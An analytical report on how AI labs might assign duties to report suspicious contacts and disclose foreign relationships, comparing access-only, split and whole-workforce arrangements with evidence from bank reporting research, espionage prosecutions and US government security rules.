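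Suppose that 10 of 1,000 transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90 per cent of the time. A bank that reports only high signals will report nine laundering transfers and 99 innocent ones, so one report in twelve is correct. That helps investigators a lot, because only one in a hundred of all transfers is laundering. If the bank reports all 1,000 transfers, investigators learn nothing from the reports.

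A bank might do this because a low signal doesn't prove that a customer is innocent. In the example, one of the 892 low-signal transfers is laundering. The bank will report a low-signal transfer if

β₀ × I₀ × F > c

where β₀ is the probability that the transfer is laundering despite the low signal, I₀ is the probability that the government discovers the truth about an unreported transfer, F is the fine, and c is the cost of filing a report. If F is very small, the bank doesn't bother to monitor. In a middle range, it monitors and reports what looks suspicious. If F is large enough, it reports everything, and the government catches no more launderers than if the bank had reported nothing.

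Takáts found that US data fitted this pattern. Fines rose steeply from the late 1990s. Suspicion reports from deposit-taking banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, while estimates of how much money was laundered stayed roughly level. The evidence isn't strong, since prosecutors may have had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks.

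Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found contrary evidence in Italy. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* compared banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality ones. So a lab can't assume that pressure to report will bury the useful reports.

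Takáts distinguishes suspicion reports, which depend on a bank's judgement, from reports that banks must file on every cash transaction over $10,000. A duty to report suspicious contacts resembles the suspicion reports, while a duty to disclose relationships is closer to the cash reports, because employees must report a tie whether or not it worries them. Universal disclosure would therefore produce a flood of unsorted reports even without the excessive fines that cause it in Takáts's model. A reviewer would learn very little, for example, from a report that a researcher from Chengdu has a sister there.

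### What investigators do with bank reports

The two kinds of bank report give a rough idea of how each duty might perform. According to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the US Treasury agency that collects the reports, banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicion reports and 21.5 million cash reports that year. The number of suspicion reports was up from 4.3 million three years earlier.

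Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, traced 11.7 per cent of their new investigations to a filing of some kind. Suspicion reports started 89.3 per cent of those cases and cash reports only 9.2 per cent. There were over four times as many cash reports as suspicion reports, so each suspicion report was more than 40 times as likely to start an investigation. The gap is very large, although the figures come from one agency and some cases may have begun with reports from earlier years.

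The US government's audit office found that law enforcement accessed only about 5.4 per cent of the cash transaction reports filed from 2014 through 2023, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). Worry about useless reports has already changed policy. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) describes a shift in both the United States and Europe from fixed rules towards a risk-based approach. Supporters of limiting contact reporting to staff with sensitive access want roughly the same from AI labs.

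But a report that doesn't start a case can still help with one. In 66.8 per cent of the investigations the IRS's criminal branch opened in fiscal year 2025, the main subject appeared in a cash report (IRS, 2026). The agency values these reports as evidence and as a way to find patterns. In a survey of about 1,400 users of FinCEN's database, 90 per cent said the data helped them identify new leads, though FinCEN warns that a low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness.

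A lab could use relationship disclosures in the same way, storing them unread until it had a reason to investigate someone. This is probably the best reply to the premise about limited attention, because an unread file takes none of a reviewer's time. It would also let the lab check a recruiter's known ties without alerting the recruiter. However, an unread disclosure gives no early warning, and the lab would still have collected private facts about 3,900 people in case it needed them for a few.

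### Whether AI can do the reading

An AI model could read 40,000 short disclosures very quickly, so reviewers' limited attention may matter less than it used to. In Takáts's model, reports lose value partly because the government sees only that a report exists. Software that reads the full account of each contact, compares it with the others and ranks the results could recover some of the lost detail. For example, it might flag that five employees have described the same consultancy under different names.

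An automated system can rank reports only by what they contain, though. A strange message has wording, a sender and a request that can be compared with others, but "My sister lives in Chengdu" offers almost nothing to analyze, however careful the analysis. Someone also has to talk to the employees the system flags. At the same error rate as before, that still means about 400 conversations about innocent relationships. Employers also face state rules on automated decisions.

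Making reports easier to file could make matters worse. In Takáts's model, the cost of filing stops a bank from reporting everything, and he warns that new technology could remove this restraint. With the invented numbers above, a fine can produce useful reports only if monitoring a transfer costs at most about eight times as much as filing a report. A lab could create a similar problem by giving staff an assistant that drafts a disclosure for every foreign name in their calendars.

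AI-assisted review therefore weakens the premise about reviewers' attention, especially for detailed reports, but the objection to intrusion remains. Many employees would rather have a tired reviewer skim their family history than have software search it for patterns.

### How much of the argument applies to suspicious contacts

The arguments for covering only staff with sensitive access are mostly objections to asking all employees about their relationships. They are much weaker as objections to asking a staff recruiter to forward a $300 consulting offer, since that is no more of an imposition than reporting a phishing email.

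The extra work is modest too. Assume again that the same lab receives one suspicious-contact report a year for every ten staff, and that each takes two hours because someone has to look into the sender. Covering everyone would produce 400 reports and take 800 hours, less than half of one reviewer's year. The table adds this to the earlier example.

| Arrangement | Relationship disclosures | Suspicious-contact reports | Hours of review |
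|---|---|---|---|
| Access-only | 1,000 | 10 | 520 |
| Split duty | 1,000 | 400 | 1,300 |
| Whole-workforce | 40,000 | 400 | 20,800 |

Extending the suspicious-contact duty to everyone adds 780 hours, while extending relationship disclosure adds 19,500. The 780-hour estimate could be too low, because a wave of fake job offers might lead every employee to send a report. Those reports would take 8,000 hours if reviewers treated each one separately, but many would describe the same few messages, and software is good at grouping duplicates.

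Takáts's model gives supporters of the access-only arrangement one good argument. If a lab harshly punishes staff for failing to report a suspicious contact, they may protect themselves by reporting every stranger who emails them. Takáts would reduce the fines for failing to report, and reduce them further as the government investigates harder. A lab can likewise train everyone to report and punish honest mistakes lightly, without exempting the 3,900 people who lack sensitive access.

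## The case for covering the whole workforce

Supporters of a whole-workforce duty argue that spies often begin with employees who don't hold the secret they are after. Someone who wants an unpublished training method first has to learn who knows it, which of those people might be persuadable, and how to meet them. Many employees who don't know the method can help with this. A recruiter at the lab knows who works on which team, and an office friend knows who is short of money. If only people with sensitive access have to report, the lab may hear nothing until the spy has finished preparing and contacts a researcher who knows the method.

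Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe espionage in much the same way. They list 44 methods of obtaining algorithmic secrets and point out that a real operation will typically combine several, in sequence or in parallel. A spy might get a company recruiter talking, use the answers to pick out a researcher with debts, and only then offer the researcher money. The recruiter would have encountered the operation weeks or months before the researcher did.

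The case for a wider duty depends heavily on how often approaches come through other staff. If nearly every approach goes straight to a researcher, a wider duty adds little. The evidence is mostly expert opinion and a few prosecutions, and it is stronger on whether indirect routes exist than on how common they are.

### Whom a narrow duty leaves out

The most obvious gap in a limited reporting duty is that it leaves out the colleagues of the staff it covers. An employee without sensitive access can introduce a stranger to a researcher, vouch for the stranger, or pass on gossip about who is unhappy. NCSC warns that foreign regimes recruit students, professors and recent graduates partly to have them report on other people of interest. A manager who knows no algorithmic secrets may also be able to add a name to an authorisation list, or press a team to work with a particular outside firm.

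Support staff often see more than their job titles suggest. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, an algorithmic secret can appear in slides for the leadership and even in marketing material, so a designer who formats the slides may see part of it. An executive assistant may understand none of the research but still know when and where the researchers will be. IT administrators have access to far more, although a sensible access list would include them anyway.

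Even some whole-workforce duties leave out contractors. Vendors with access to information are one of the 44 methods, but a staff handbook binds only staff. To cover an outside payroll firm or the company that cleans its secure floor, a lab has to write the duty into its contract with that company and tell the company's employees where to send a report.

Limiting the duty to staff with access also misses early warning signs in relationships that begin before a person gains access. Suppose a junior engineer in customer support software becomes friendly with a consultant, then moves to the pretraining team 18 months later. The engineer's reporting duties start on the day of the move. The lab can ask about current relationships then, and will hear about a fiancé or a business partner. It is much less likely to hear about odd questions the consultant asked in the first month of the friendship,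 which the engineer may have forgotten. If the engineer has since done the consultant a few favours, the engineer also has a reason to keep quiet.

NCSC describes foreign regimes recruiting students and graduates whom they can later place inside the US government. An AI lab faces the same risk with its interns and junior hires, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list "candidate placement", or getting a spy's own recruit hired, among spies' methods.

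A duty can also miss people when the employer ties it to a job title. For example, NCSC notes that the principal investigator, who leads a project funded by a US research grant, generally doesn't have to list the researchers who will work on it, even though they can have much the same access and their own foreign collaborations. Supporters of an access-only arrangement can fairly answer that the list of who is covered is poorly designed and should be improved.

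Former employees are harder to deal with because a researcher who resigns still knows the training methods but is usually no longer bound by the employer's reporting rules. NCSC considers top talent potentially more valuable to an adversary than the technology itself. In one of its examples, a government-backed Chinese recruitment centre offered an expert at a US government laboratory subsidised housing and $550,000 a year in research funding. An offer like that may arrive after the expert has changed jobs, when no security team expects a report.

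None of the three arrangements solves this problem, because they cover only current staff. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* keeps some restrictions on the custodians of the weights after they leave. A lab could also ask all departing researchers to keep reporting approaches for a few years, but it would have little power to make them. A friendly exit interview and an email address that still works may lead to more reports than a contract clause would.

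### What RAND's experts thought

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their ratings on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten in their own time, and the researchers followed up with interviews. The experts judged how feasible each method of obtaining secrets would be for each of RAND's five classes of attacker.

The participants were consistently most concerned about human intelligence, meaning espionage through people. They worried especially about employees who accidentally give away sensitive information in casual conversation, at social events or in conference talks. They also thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit former employees. Eliciting information and exploiting former employees are two of the six attack methods that the study added to RAND's earlier list for weights, mainly because people can pass on algorithmic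 secrets by talking.

Twenty people is a small sample for judging 44 methods against five classes of attacker. The study describes them as experts in security engineering and in AI research, safety, hardware and software security. It doesn't list counterintelligence among their fields, although the researchers also drew on their own experience of intelligence operations.

It's also unclear what the scores measure. One chapter describes experts rating feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high), but another describes yes-or-no answers that the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. If the second description is right, a score near 5 means that almost all the experts thought an attack was possible, not necessarily that they thought it was easy.

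The ratings support at most half of the argument for covering the whole workforce. They suggest that attackers will go through people, but the experts rated methods and didn't estimate which employees a spy would contact first. Elicitation could be highly feasible and still happen mainly to researchers. Contact reporting is also poorly suited to accidental leaks, since someone who lets a secret slip at a party without noticing won't know to report it. Training people in what not to discuss would do more to prevent those leaks.

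### Two employees at Twitter

A lab could test this more concretely by checking, for each prosecution, what the person had access to and whether a narrow duty would have applied to them.

US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, and a third man, Ahmed Almutairi. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*, the three had roles in fraudulently accessing private information in certain users' accounts and giving it to Saudi officials. Abouammo managed media partnerships in the Middle East, and Alzabarah was an engineer who helped keep the site running. The complaint alleged that neither needed users' private details for his job. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent. Alzabarah had left for Saudi Arabia before the charges.

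An access list based on job descriptions could easily have missed a partnerships manager, but one based on what each account could open should have included both men. The case therefore supports careful access lists about as well as it supports a reporting duty for all staff.

The Saudi case shows a different problem with limiting the duty to staff with access to model weights or algorithmic secrets. The Saudi officials wanted information about users, and an AI lab stores its users' conversations, which can reveal a lot about them. If a lab counted only access to its own technology as sensitive, the duty would leave out people who could look up a dissident's chats.

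The Twitter case is also relevant because two of the company's employees worked for the same foreign government. A government that recruits two people may well have approached others who refused. A contact-reporting duty can reach those who refused, but an employee who has agreed to help a foreign state is unlikely to report it. If the duty covers only a short list of staff, the people who refused may not be on it and may never think to tell anyone.

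### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software to make graphics processors more efficient for machine learning, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026). He took confidential information about Google's AI chips and networking hardware. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary, the 2024 indictment alleged that he moved files to a personal account while secretly affiliating himself with Chinese AI companies. He had founded one of the companies.

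In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that in August the judge upheld the theft convictions but acquitted him of espionage, because the evidence didn't prove that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

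Any sensible access list at Google would have included an engineer who could access thousands of pages of trade secrets, but a list copied from RAND's definitions might have left that engineer out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat computing power as a separate input to AI and exclude it from "algorithmic insights", so a lab that designs its own chips would have to add its hardware engineers to the list.

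Ding's case gives little support to the view that espionage starts with people who lack access, because he had plenty of access. A duty to report suspicious contacts also fits the case poorly, since the main thing he hid was his own business. A rule about outside work would have covered the start-up, and employers can apply such a rule to everybody without asking about their families. But Ding was already hiding the start-up, and he might have kept hiding it even if he'd had to fill in another form.

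### The recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national, on a charge of secretly recording conversations. Prosecutors allege that he hid a device behind the television in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty. Constantin (2026), in *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January*, reports that the trial will begin on 20 January 2027 and that prosecutors haven't charged him with espionage.

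An OpenAI employee was arrested after a listening device was found in a conference room. The complaint says he was near the room half a dozen times in September without authority to enter it, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The complaint also says he used a productivity tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI has seen no sign that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. But the FBI says people discussed proprietary research in that room, according to Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026).

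If the allegations are true, this case supports a wide duty better than the other two. A hidden recorder can collect information that its user isn't allowed to access, so an access list wouldn't show everything that person could obtain. Alfozan worked on the product team, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report on his court appearance. Product engineers don't necessarily know algorithmic secrets, so an access-only duty might not have applied to him. A receptionist could also answer the questions he allegedly asked about rooms and calendars.

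Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family tried several times to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. Receiving a job offer isn't wrongdoing. According to a court filing quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both. The Saudi link may prove irrelevant. In late November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating.

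A lab could reasonably want to know when someone close to a foreign government repeatedly tries to hire its staff. It can write a clear rule requiring every employee to report these attempts. The same person may be making offers to several employees, most of whom have nothing to hide.

### What the cases leave out

Of the four employees in these cases, three were engineers and one managed partnerships. None was a recruiter or receptionist whom a spy used to find somebody else. That seems to weaken the case for covering the whole workforce, but prosecutions are unlikely to reveal such people because indictments name those who allegedly took something. An employee who innocently mentioned a colleague's project over dinner has committed no crime, and may never learn that the remark mattered.

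The US Defense Department's Resource Exfiltration Project gives limited support to a wide duty. It is the source of RAND's figure that others had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases. Supporters can plausibly argue that the people who notice such behaviour aren't all on an access list, but the percentage alone doesn't establish this, since the witnesses may have worked on the same sensitive team as the offender. In most cases the study recorded no such warning, so even perfect reporting by colleagues would have left many offenders undetected.

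### How many reports a narrow duty might lose

A simple formula helps to show when the extra coverage matters. Call employees with sensitive access "inside" and everyone else on the staff "outside". Then:

share of approaches reported = (inside share × inside reporting rate) + (outside share × outside reporting rate)

The two shares are the proportions of approaches that go to each group, and the two rates are the proportions that each group reports. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 per cent of approaches go to people inside. Suppose also that, under a universal suspicious-contact duty, people inside report 60 per cent of the approaches they receive and people outside report 20 per cent. The lab then hears of 36 per cent of all approaches (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36).

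If the lab drops the duty for staff without access to weights or secrets, and their reporting rate falls to 5 per cent, the overall rate becomes 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.27, or 27 per cent. That is a quarter fewer reports than when the duty covers the whole workforce.

The loss equals the outside share multiplied by the fall in the outside reporting rate. A lab probably doesn't know either number, and the next table varies each of them.

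| Assumption | Universal duty | Narrow duty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 36% | 27% | 9 points |
| 80% of approaches go inside | 52% | 49% | 3 points |
| 20% of approaches go inside | 28% | 16% | 12 points |
| People outside report 15% without a duty | 36% | 33% | 3 points |

The last row supports the access-only arrangement. RAND proposes training all staff to report suspicious activity, and if good training achieves most of the benefit, making reports compulsory adds only three points. A lab could test this by sending staff fake consulting offers before and after it introduced a reporting duty.

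A universal duty might also make people inside less attentive, for example if the lab replaces a serious briefing for researchers with a dull video for everyone. In the original example, the inside reporting rate would have to fall from 60 per cent to 37.5 per cent before the universal duty produced no more reports than the narrow one. A lab can avoid such a steep drop by keeping the briefing.

The main attraction of a wide duty is that a report from staff without access may arrive before the spy has contacted anyone with it. The formula leaves this out because it counts every report equally. Suppose a spy first approaches three employees without access to find out who works on pretraining, and each decides independently whether to report. With a 20 per cent reporting rate, the chance that at least one of them reports is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. With a 5 per cent rate, it is 1 − 0.95³,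 or about 14 per cent.

The difference is larger when the insider-risk team needs two reports to see a pattern. If the spy approaches ten people outside, the team has about a 62 per cent chance of receiving at least two reports at the higher rate, and about 9 per cent at the lower one. These figures are rough because they treat employees as independent, when in fact they talk to each other and attend the same training. Still, a modest rise in each person's reporting rate can matter a great deal against a spy who contacts many people.

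### From approaches to relationships

The arguments so far favour asking all staff to report suspicious approaches. Some supporters of covering the whole workforce would also have everyone disclose relationships. Their best argument is that a partner who seems ordinary may be gathering information. For example, a company recruiter's fiancé could spend two years learning which researchers have money troubles, and the recruiter would have no suspicious approach to report.

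The risk is real, but the three prosecutions give little reason to think that universal disclosure would reduce it much. They involved alleged work for foreign officials, an undeclared company, and job offers from a member of a royal family, and none centred on a secret romance or an undeclared relative. A lab can ask every employee to report those things without collecting the names of everyone's partners. Three cases can't show that romantic espionage is rare, though, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include seduction among the methods they list.

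Even universal disclosure might not expose the recruiter's fiancé. The insider-risk team would probably learn his name, nationality and occupation, and a competent spy will have prepared convincing answers for all three. That is a small benefit from questions that intrude on every employee and create so much extra review.

A lab can close several of the gaps in other ways. It can ask people moving into sensitive jobs about their existing relationships before giving them access. It can put executives on the access list because of what they can authorise, and perhaps add the few recruiters who hire for its most secret teams. Everyone else would have to report suspicious approaches, as the US Defense Department requires of its personnel.

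A split duty still accepts the risk posed by the ordinary recruiter with the patient fiancé. It relies on compartments to limit what the recruiter can give away, and on researchers to report the approach that eventually follows.

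## How governments divide reporting duties by access

Under a split duty, a company recruiter would have to report a stranger's consulting offer but not a foreign fiancé, while a pretraining researcher would have to report both. A good argument for this split is that the two duties are useful for different reasons, so they should cover different people.

An employee's report of a suspicious approach can protect colleagues, so its value depends on whom spies approach. Disclosing a relationship mostly helps the lab understand how someone might put pressure on that one employee, which matters less when the employee has little to give away, as is true of most of the lab's recruiters.

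The split also gives employees practice at reporting before they have to disclose personal matters. Someone who has forwarded a few odd messages to the insider-risk team, and got a quick, friendly answer each time, will probably find it easier to tell that team about a fiancé after moving to a sensitive role. If only staff with access had to report, that disclosure might be the employee's first dealing with the insider-risk team.

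A split duty still relies on staff without access to notice when a friendship turns into an approach.

US government practice is the main precedent, although only some of its rules amount to a split duty.

### Directive 3 and people with clearances

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information. The main US levels are Secret and, above it, Top Secret. *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets out what clearance holders must report about themselves.

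Directive 3 applies to "covered individuals", meaning people who have access to classified information or hold a sensitive position. They include contractors, consultants and grant recipients as well as government employees. The president, members of Congress, federal judges and state governors are exempt. A lab has no constitutional reason to exempt its founders in the same way.

A sensitive position is one whose holder could materially harm national security because of the nature of the job, even without access to classified information. The government's reporting duties therefore cover somewhat more people than those who can read secrets. At an AI lab, the equivalent group might include an executive who never opens the training code but can add names to an authorisation list.

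All covered individuals must report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence organisation. They must also report a continuing association with a foreign national that involves "bonds of affection, personal obligation, or intimate contact", and any contact in which they exchange personal information with a foreign national. This applies whether they met in person or online. They don't have to report casual public contact, and after the first report they need to provide an update only if the relationship changes significantly. They report the foreign national's name, citizenship and occupation, and how long and how often the two have been in touch.

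This is a relationship-disclosure duty, since people must report a contact even if nothing about it seems wrong. But it covers only unofficial contacts, and each agency decides what its people report about foreigners they meet through work. The same rule would leave a large gap at an AI lab, where a researcher's foreign friends are often co-authors or former colleagues.

Beyond these common rules, Directive 3 sets out separate lists for people at the Secret and Top Secret levels.

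| Subject | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Close tie to a foreign national | Report | Report |
| Foreign citizenship or passport | Report | Report |
| Attempt to extract classified information | Report | Report |
| Money | Bankruptcy, or a debt more than 120 days overdue | The same, plus garnished wages and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more |
| Home life | Not on the list | Marriage, a live-in partner, or a foreign flatmate who stays over 30 days |
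| Foreign interests | Not on the list | Business, bank accounts, property, voting in a foreign election, or adopting a foreign child |

Getting a Secret clearance adds far more to a person's duty to report foreign friendships than moving up to Top Secret does. The higher level mainly adds duties to report on money, property and home life, including marriage to a fellow citizen. A lab that wanted several tiers of disclosure could likewise ask everyone with sensitive access about close ties, but only the custodians of the weights about their finances.

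Agencies can add to the lists. A memo from the Department of Defense (2020) added cryptocurrency that a foreign state backs or manages, and some court orders about mental health. Under the U.S. Army's *Army Implementation of Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, covered individuals must report every listed activity whether or not they have access to classified information, which removes the distinction between tiers. One list is probably easier to teach than three, but people in less sensitive jobs give up more privacy for the sake of simpler paperwork. A lab could easily drift toward a single list too.

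### Defence contractors

Companies that do classified work for the US government are the closest legal comparison to AI labs, because they are private employers whose staff have very different levels of access. A rule in the Federal Register (2020) applied Directive 3 to all their cleared employees. *Reporting requirements*, section 117.8 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the companies' own duties and still relied on Directive 3 in July 2026.

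Section 117.8 requires the company to report suspicious contacts with its cleared employees. These include any attempt by a person of any nationality to elicit information from them, and any contact that suggests a foreign intelligence service may be targeting them. The company must also report attempts to enter its cleared facility without authorisation. If it learns of possible espionage at any of its locations, it must promptly report this to the FBI in writing, regardless of who noticed the signs.

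The company must make sure that cleared employees know what to report, but the section doesn't require it to teach anyone else. A recruiter without a clearance has no personal duty under the section to report the consulting offer, so if the recruiter deletes it without telling anyone, neither the recruiter nor the company has broken the rule. If the recruiter does mention the offer and it looks like possible espionage, the company must tell the FBI.

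Section 117.8 is therefore closer to an access-only arrangement than to a split duty, and supporters of that arrangement can fairly cite it. They can also point out that it governs private companies, while the stronger examples of a split duty come from government departments and a nuclear weapons laboratory.

However, the contractor rule may be too narrow. In *Your Next Insider Threat May Start with a Job Application*, Ouellette (2026) describes a January 2026 report by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees contractors' security. According to the report, foreign intelligence services increasingly approach contractors through hiring, recruiting and professional outreach, and CVs made up a significant portion of the reported attempts to collect information. Ouellette, a lawyer, argues that contractors' security programmes have mostly overlooked recruiters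 and business development staff, and recommends training them and encouraging early reports.

Recruiters are the staff most likely to read a spy's CV, so this is better evidence for a wide duty to report suspicious contacts than a general warning about espionage. It doesn't show how often spies approach staff without access, because DCSA can count only what contractors report, and the rules contractors follow focus on cleared employees. If many recruiters delete strange messages instead of reporting them, hiring could account for a larger share of approaches than DCSA knows.

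### A duty for the whole Defense Department

The Department of Defense's *Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting (CIAR)* (Directive 5240.06, 2011) covers far more people. As amended in 2013, it applies to all active and reserve military personnel and all the department's civilian employees, whether or not they hold a clearance. It covers contractors only if the department writes it into their contracts.

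Staff must report contact with anyone they know or suspect has links to a foreign intelligence service, attempts by unauthorised people to obtain classified or sensitive information, and listening devices they find in secure areas. New staff get training within 30 days and again every year, preferably in a classroom with someone who has counterintelligence experience. Missing the training doesn't excuse anyone from reporting. If no counterintelligence staff are available, employees tell a supervisor, commander or security officer, who has 72 hours to pass the report on.

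Soldiers who fail to report can face punishment under military law, and civilians can face discipline. In 2011 the Federation of American Scientists said the directive "effectively deputizes millions" of employees as counterintelligence agents or informants.

That criticism is partly justified, because the list of reportable behaviour covers colleagues as well as outsiders. One item is trying to gain wider access to classified information by volunteering for work beyond one's normal responsibilities, which many ambitious people do. A lab that wants a suspicious-contact duty can copy the items about outsiders and omit this one, because it would encourage researchers to report each other for being enthusiastic.

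Under Directive 5240.06 and Directive 3, all Defense Department staff must report signs of espionage, and covered individuals must also report their relationships. A standards catalogue lists an August 2020 version of the department's *Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting (CIAR)* as active and the most current.

### Sandia's single list

Sandia National Laboratories designs parts of US nuclear weapons and has staff with and without clearances. Its reporting list (2023, revised June 2025) covers both groups. Everyone in the workforce must report the listed events, except those in red, which apply only to people who hold or have applied for a clearance. The usual deadline is two working days.

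The list covers "substantive contact" with a foreign national, which means an enduring relationship that involves emotional bonds or a lot of shared information. A separate item covers contact with foreign nationals whose requests could be attempts at exploitation or elicitation. Substantive contact excludes family members, but another item covers an immediate relative who moves to or from a country on Sandia's sensitive list. An employee with a sister abroad therefore doesn't have to report every phone call, but the laboratory still learns about such a move, the change most likely to expose the sister to pressure.

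A common list also helps people who change jobs, because an employee about to apply for a clearance can see in advance which questions will become compulsory. Unclear rules can cause trouble even for people who want to follow them. ClearanceJobs, a news site for clearance holders, describes how Directive 3, the clearance form and agencies' extra demands can conflict and lead to frustration and sometimes to allegations of non-compliance.

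### One friendship under the US rules

Suppose a Defense Department employee meets a foreign researcher at a conference, and they become close friends outside work. After a year, the friend stays in the employee's spare room for two months, then asks how an unpublished method works. The work is sensitive but not classified. The table compares three possible employees, the first of whom has no clearance and doesn't hold a sensitive position.

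| Event | No clearance | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A casual chat at the conference | No report | No report | No report |
| The close friendship | No report | Report | Report |
| Two months in the spare room | No report | Update if the relationship has changed significantly | Report a foreign flatmate |
| The question about unpublished work | Report | Report | Report |

Directive 3 covers any contact with a foreign national that involves an exchange of personal information, so the two cleared employees might have to report the casual chat. The directive doesn't define "personal information", and swapping private phone numbers might count.

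All three employees have to report the question about the unpublished method, mainly because Directive 5240.06 covers attempts to obtain sensitive information. Directive 3's item on elicitation applies only to information that is classified or that a law specifically protects from disclosure. If the friend had asked about classified work, the two cleared employees would have had to report it under both directives.

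At a defence contractor, by contrast, an employee with no clearance has no personal reporting duty under Section 117.8. The section covers attempts to elicit information from cleared employees, whether or not the information is classified. DCSA (2021) guidance for contractors recommends reporting any suspicious conversation, including one with a personal contact who asks about colleagues or job duties, because elicitation can be subtle and a request from someone familiar can seem harmless.

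If the employee has a clearance, the security office has known about the friend for a year by the time the friend asks the question. It could have checked whether anyone else had reported the same person, or briefed the employee on what to watch for. If the employee has no clearance, the office could first hear about the friend after the question, and only if the employee recognises the friend's curiosity as suspicious. Splitting the duty means accepting this delay. The delay matters less at a lab with good compartments, because an employee without access can't explain the method, though they could still introduce the friend to somebody who can.

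### How the nuclear reliability programme works

RAND's stricter insider-risk tier, for people with direct access to weights, borrows from the US military's programme for staff who work with nuclear weapons. That programme's rules are in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), last amended in May 2022.

The programme first classifies jobs as "critical" or "controlled". People in critical positions usually have access to a nuclear weapon and enough technical knowledge to misuse it without being caught. People in controlled positions either have access without that knowledge or guard weapons. The programme does not cover clerks and cooks in the same unit. The military must keep the number of covered positions to the minimum that the mission requires, and officials review these positions every year.

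Before someone starts work in one of these positions, a certifying official decides whether they are reliable. The official must see their staff often enough to judge them. Candidates for critical positions must qualify for a Top Secret clearance, and candidates for controlled positions for a Secret one. A medical officer screens their health records, and they take a drug test. The official also reads their personnel file and interviews them in person, explaining that they'll have to report their own problems and their colleagues'. If the need is urgent, a person can start before a new investigation is complete, but can't form a two-person team with anyone else whose investigation is incomplete.

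Evaluation continues as long as the person holds the job. The certifying official watches their behaviour on and off duty, and can check their medical, police and credit records. Some staff who work on nuclear command and control also take random lie-detector tests, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025).

People in the programme must report anything about themselves or each other that may affect reliability, such as heavy drinking or serious debt. A certifying official who is worried about someone can suspend them from nuclear duties for up to three months, and can extend the suspension in three-month steps to a year. Suspension doesn't start the process of removal, so a person going through a divorce can stop handling weapons for a while and then return.

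If the official decides that somebody no longer meets the standard, they must give written reasons within 15 working days. A more senior official then reviews the case and tells the person the outcome within 15 working days after the review. A confirmed removal goes on the person's permanent record, although they can apply to return if the cause no longer exists.

The programme's nine groups of suitability factors include mental health, money, crime, alcohol and misuse of computers, but not foreign contacts. Concealing something that could expose a person to blackmail does count against them, but the routine duty to report a foreign partner comes from Directive 3, which applies to these staff because they hold clearances. A lab that copied the nuclear manual without the clearance system would monitor its researchers for problems such as drinking, but might never learn that one of them had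 a foreign partner.

### Whether the nuclear model fits an AI lab

The nuclear programme's approach suits weights quite well, because a person has to get near a weapon or its controls to misuse it. The manual sensibly doesn't count visitors as having access if a certified person who could detect tampering is watching them. A lab could likewise skip the health screening for a supervised technician who repairs a server in the weights room.

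The nuclear programme is a poor model for protecting algorithmic secrets. A certified escort can stop a technician from copying a file but not from remembering an overheard conversation. The programme also doesn't cover people for their technical knowledge alone, so a weapons expert who moves to a job without access leaves it. Under the same rule, a pretraining researcher who moved to a team without access would no longer be covered, despite still knowing the training method. The government's rules on classified information are a better model because they attach duties to what people may learn. This matches the priorities of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who treat compartments as the central principle for protecting secrets.

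The workload looks manageable for a small group. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked*, the programme covered 12,000 airmen in 2012 and took nearly 38,000 hours of work at bases, or a little over three hours per person. RAND's caps would give 170 people access to the weights, and covering them at the same rate would take about 540 hours, less than a third of one reviewer's year. A lab would probably spend more time per person at first, because it would have to set up medical reviews and appeals that the Air Force already had.

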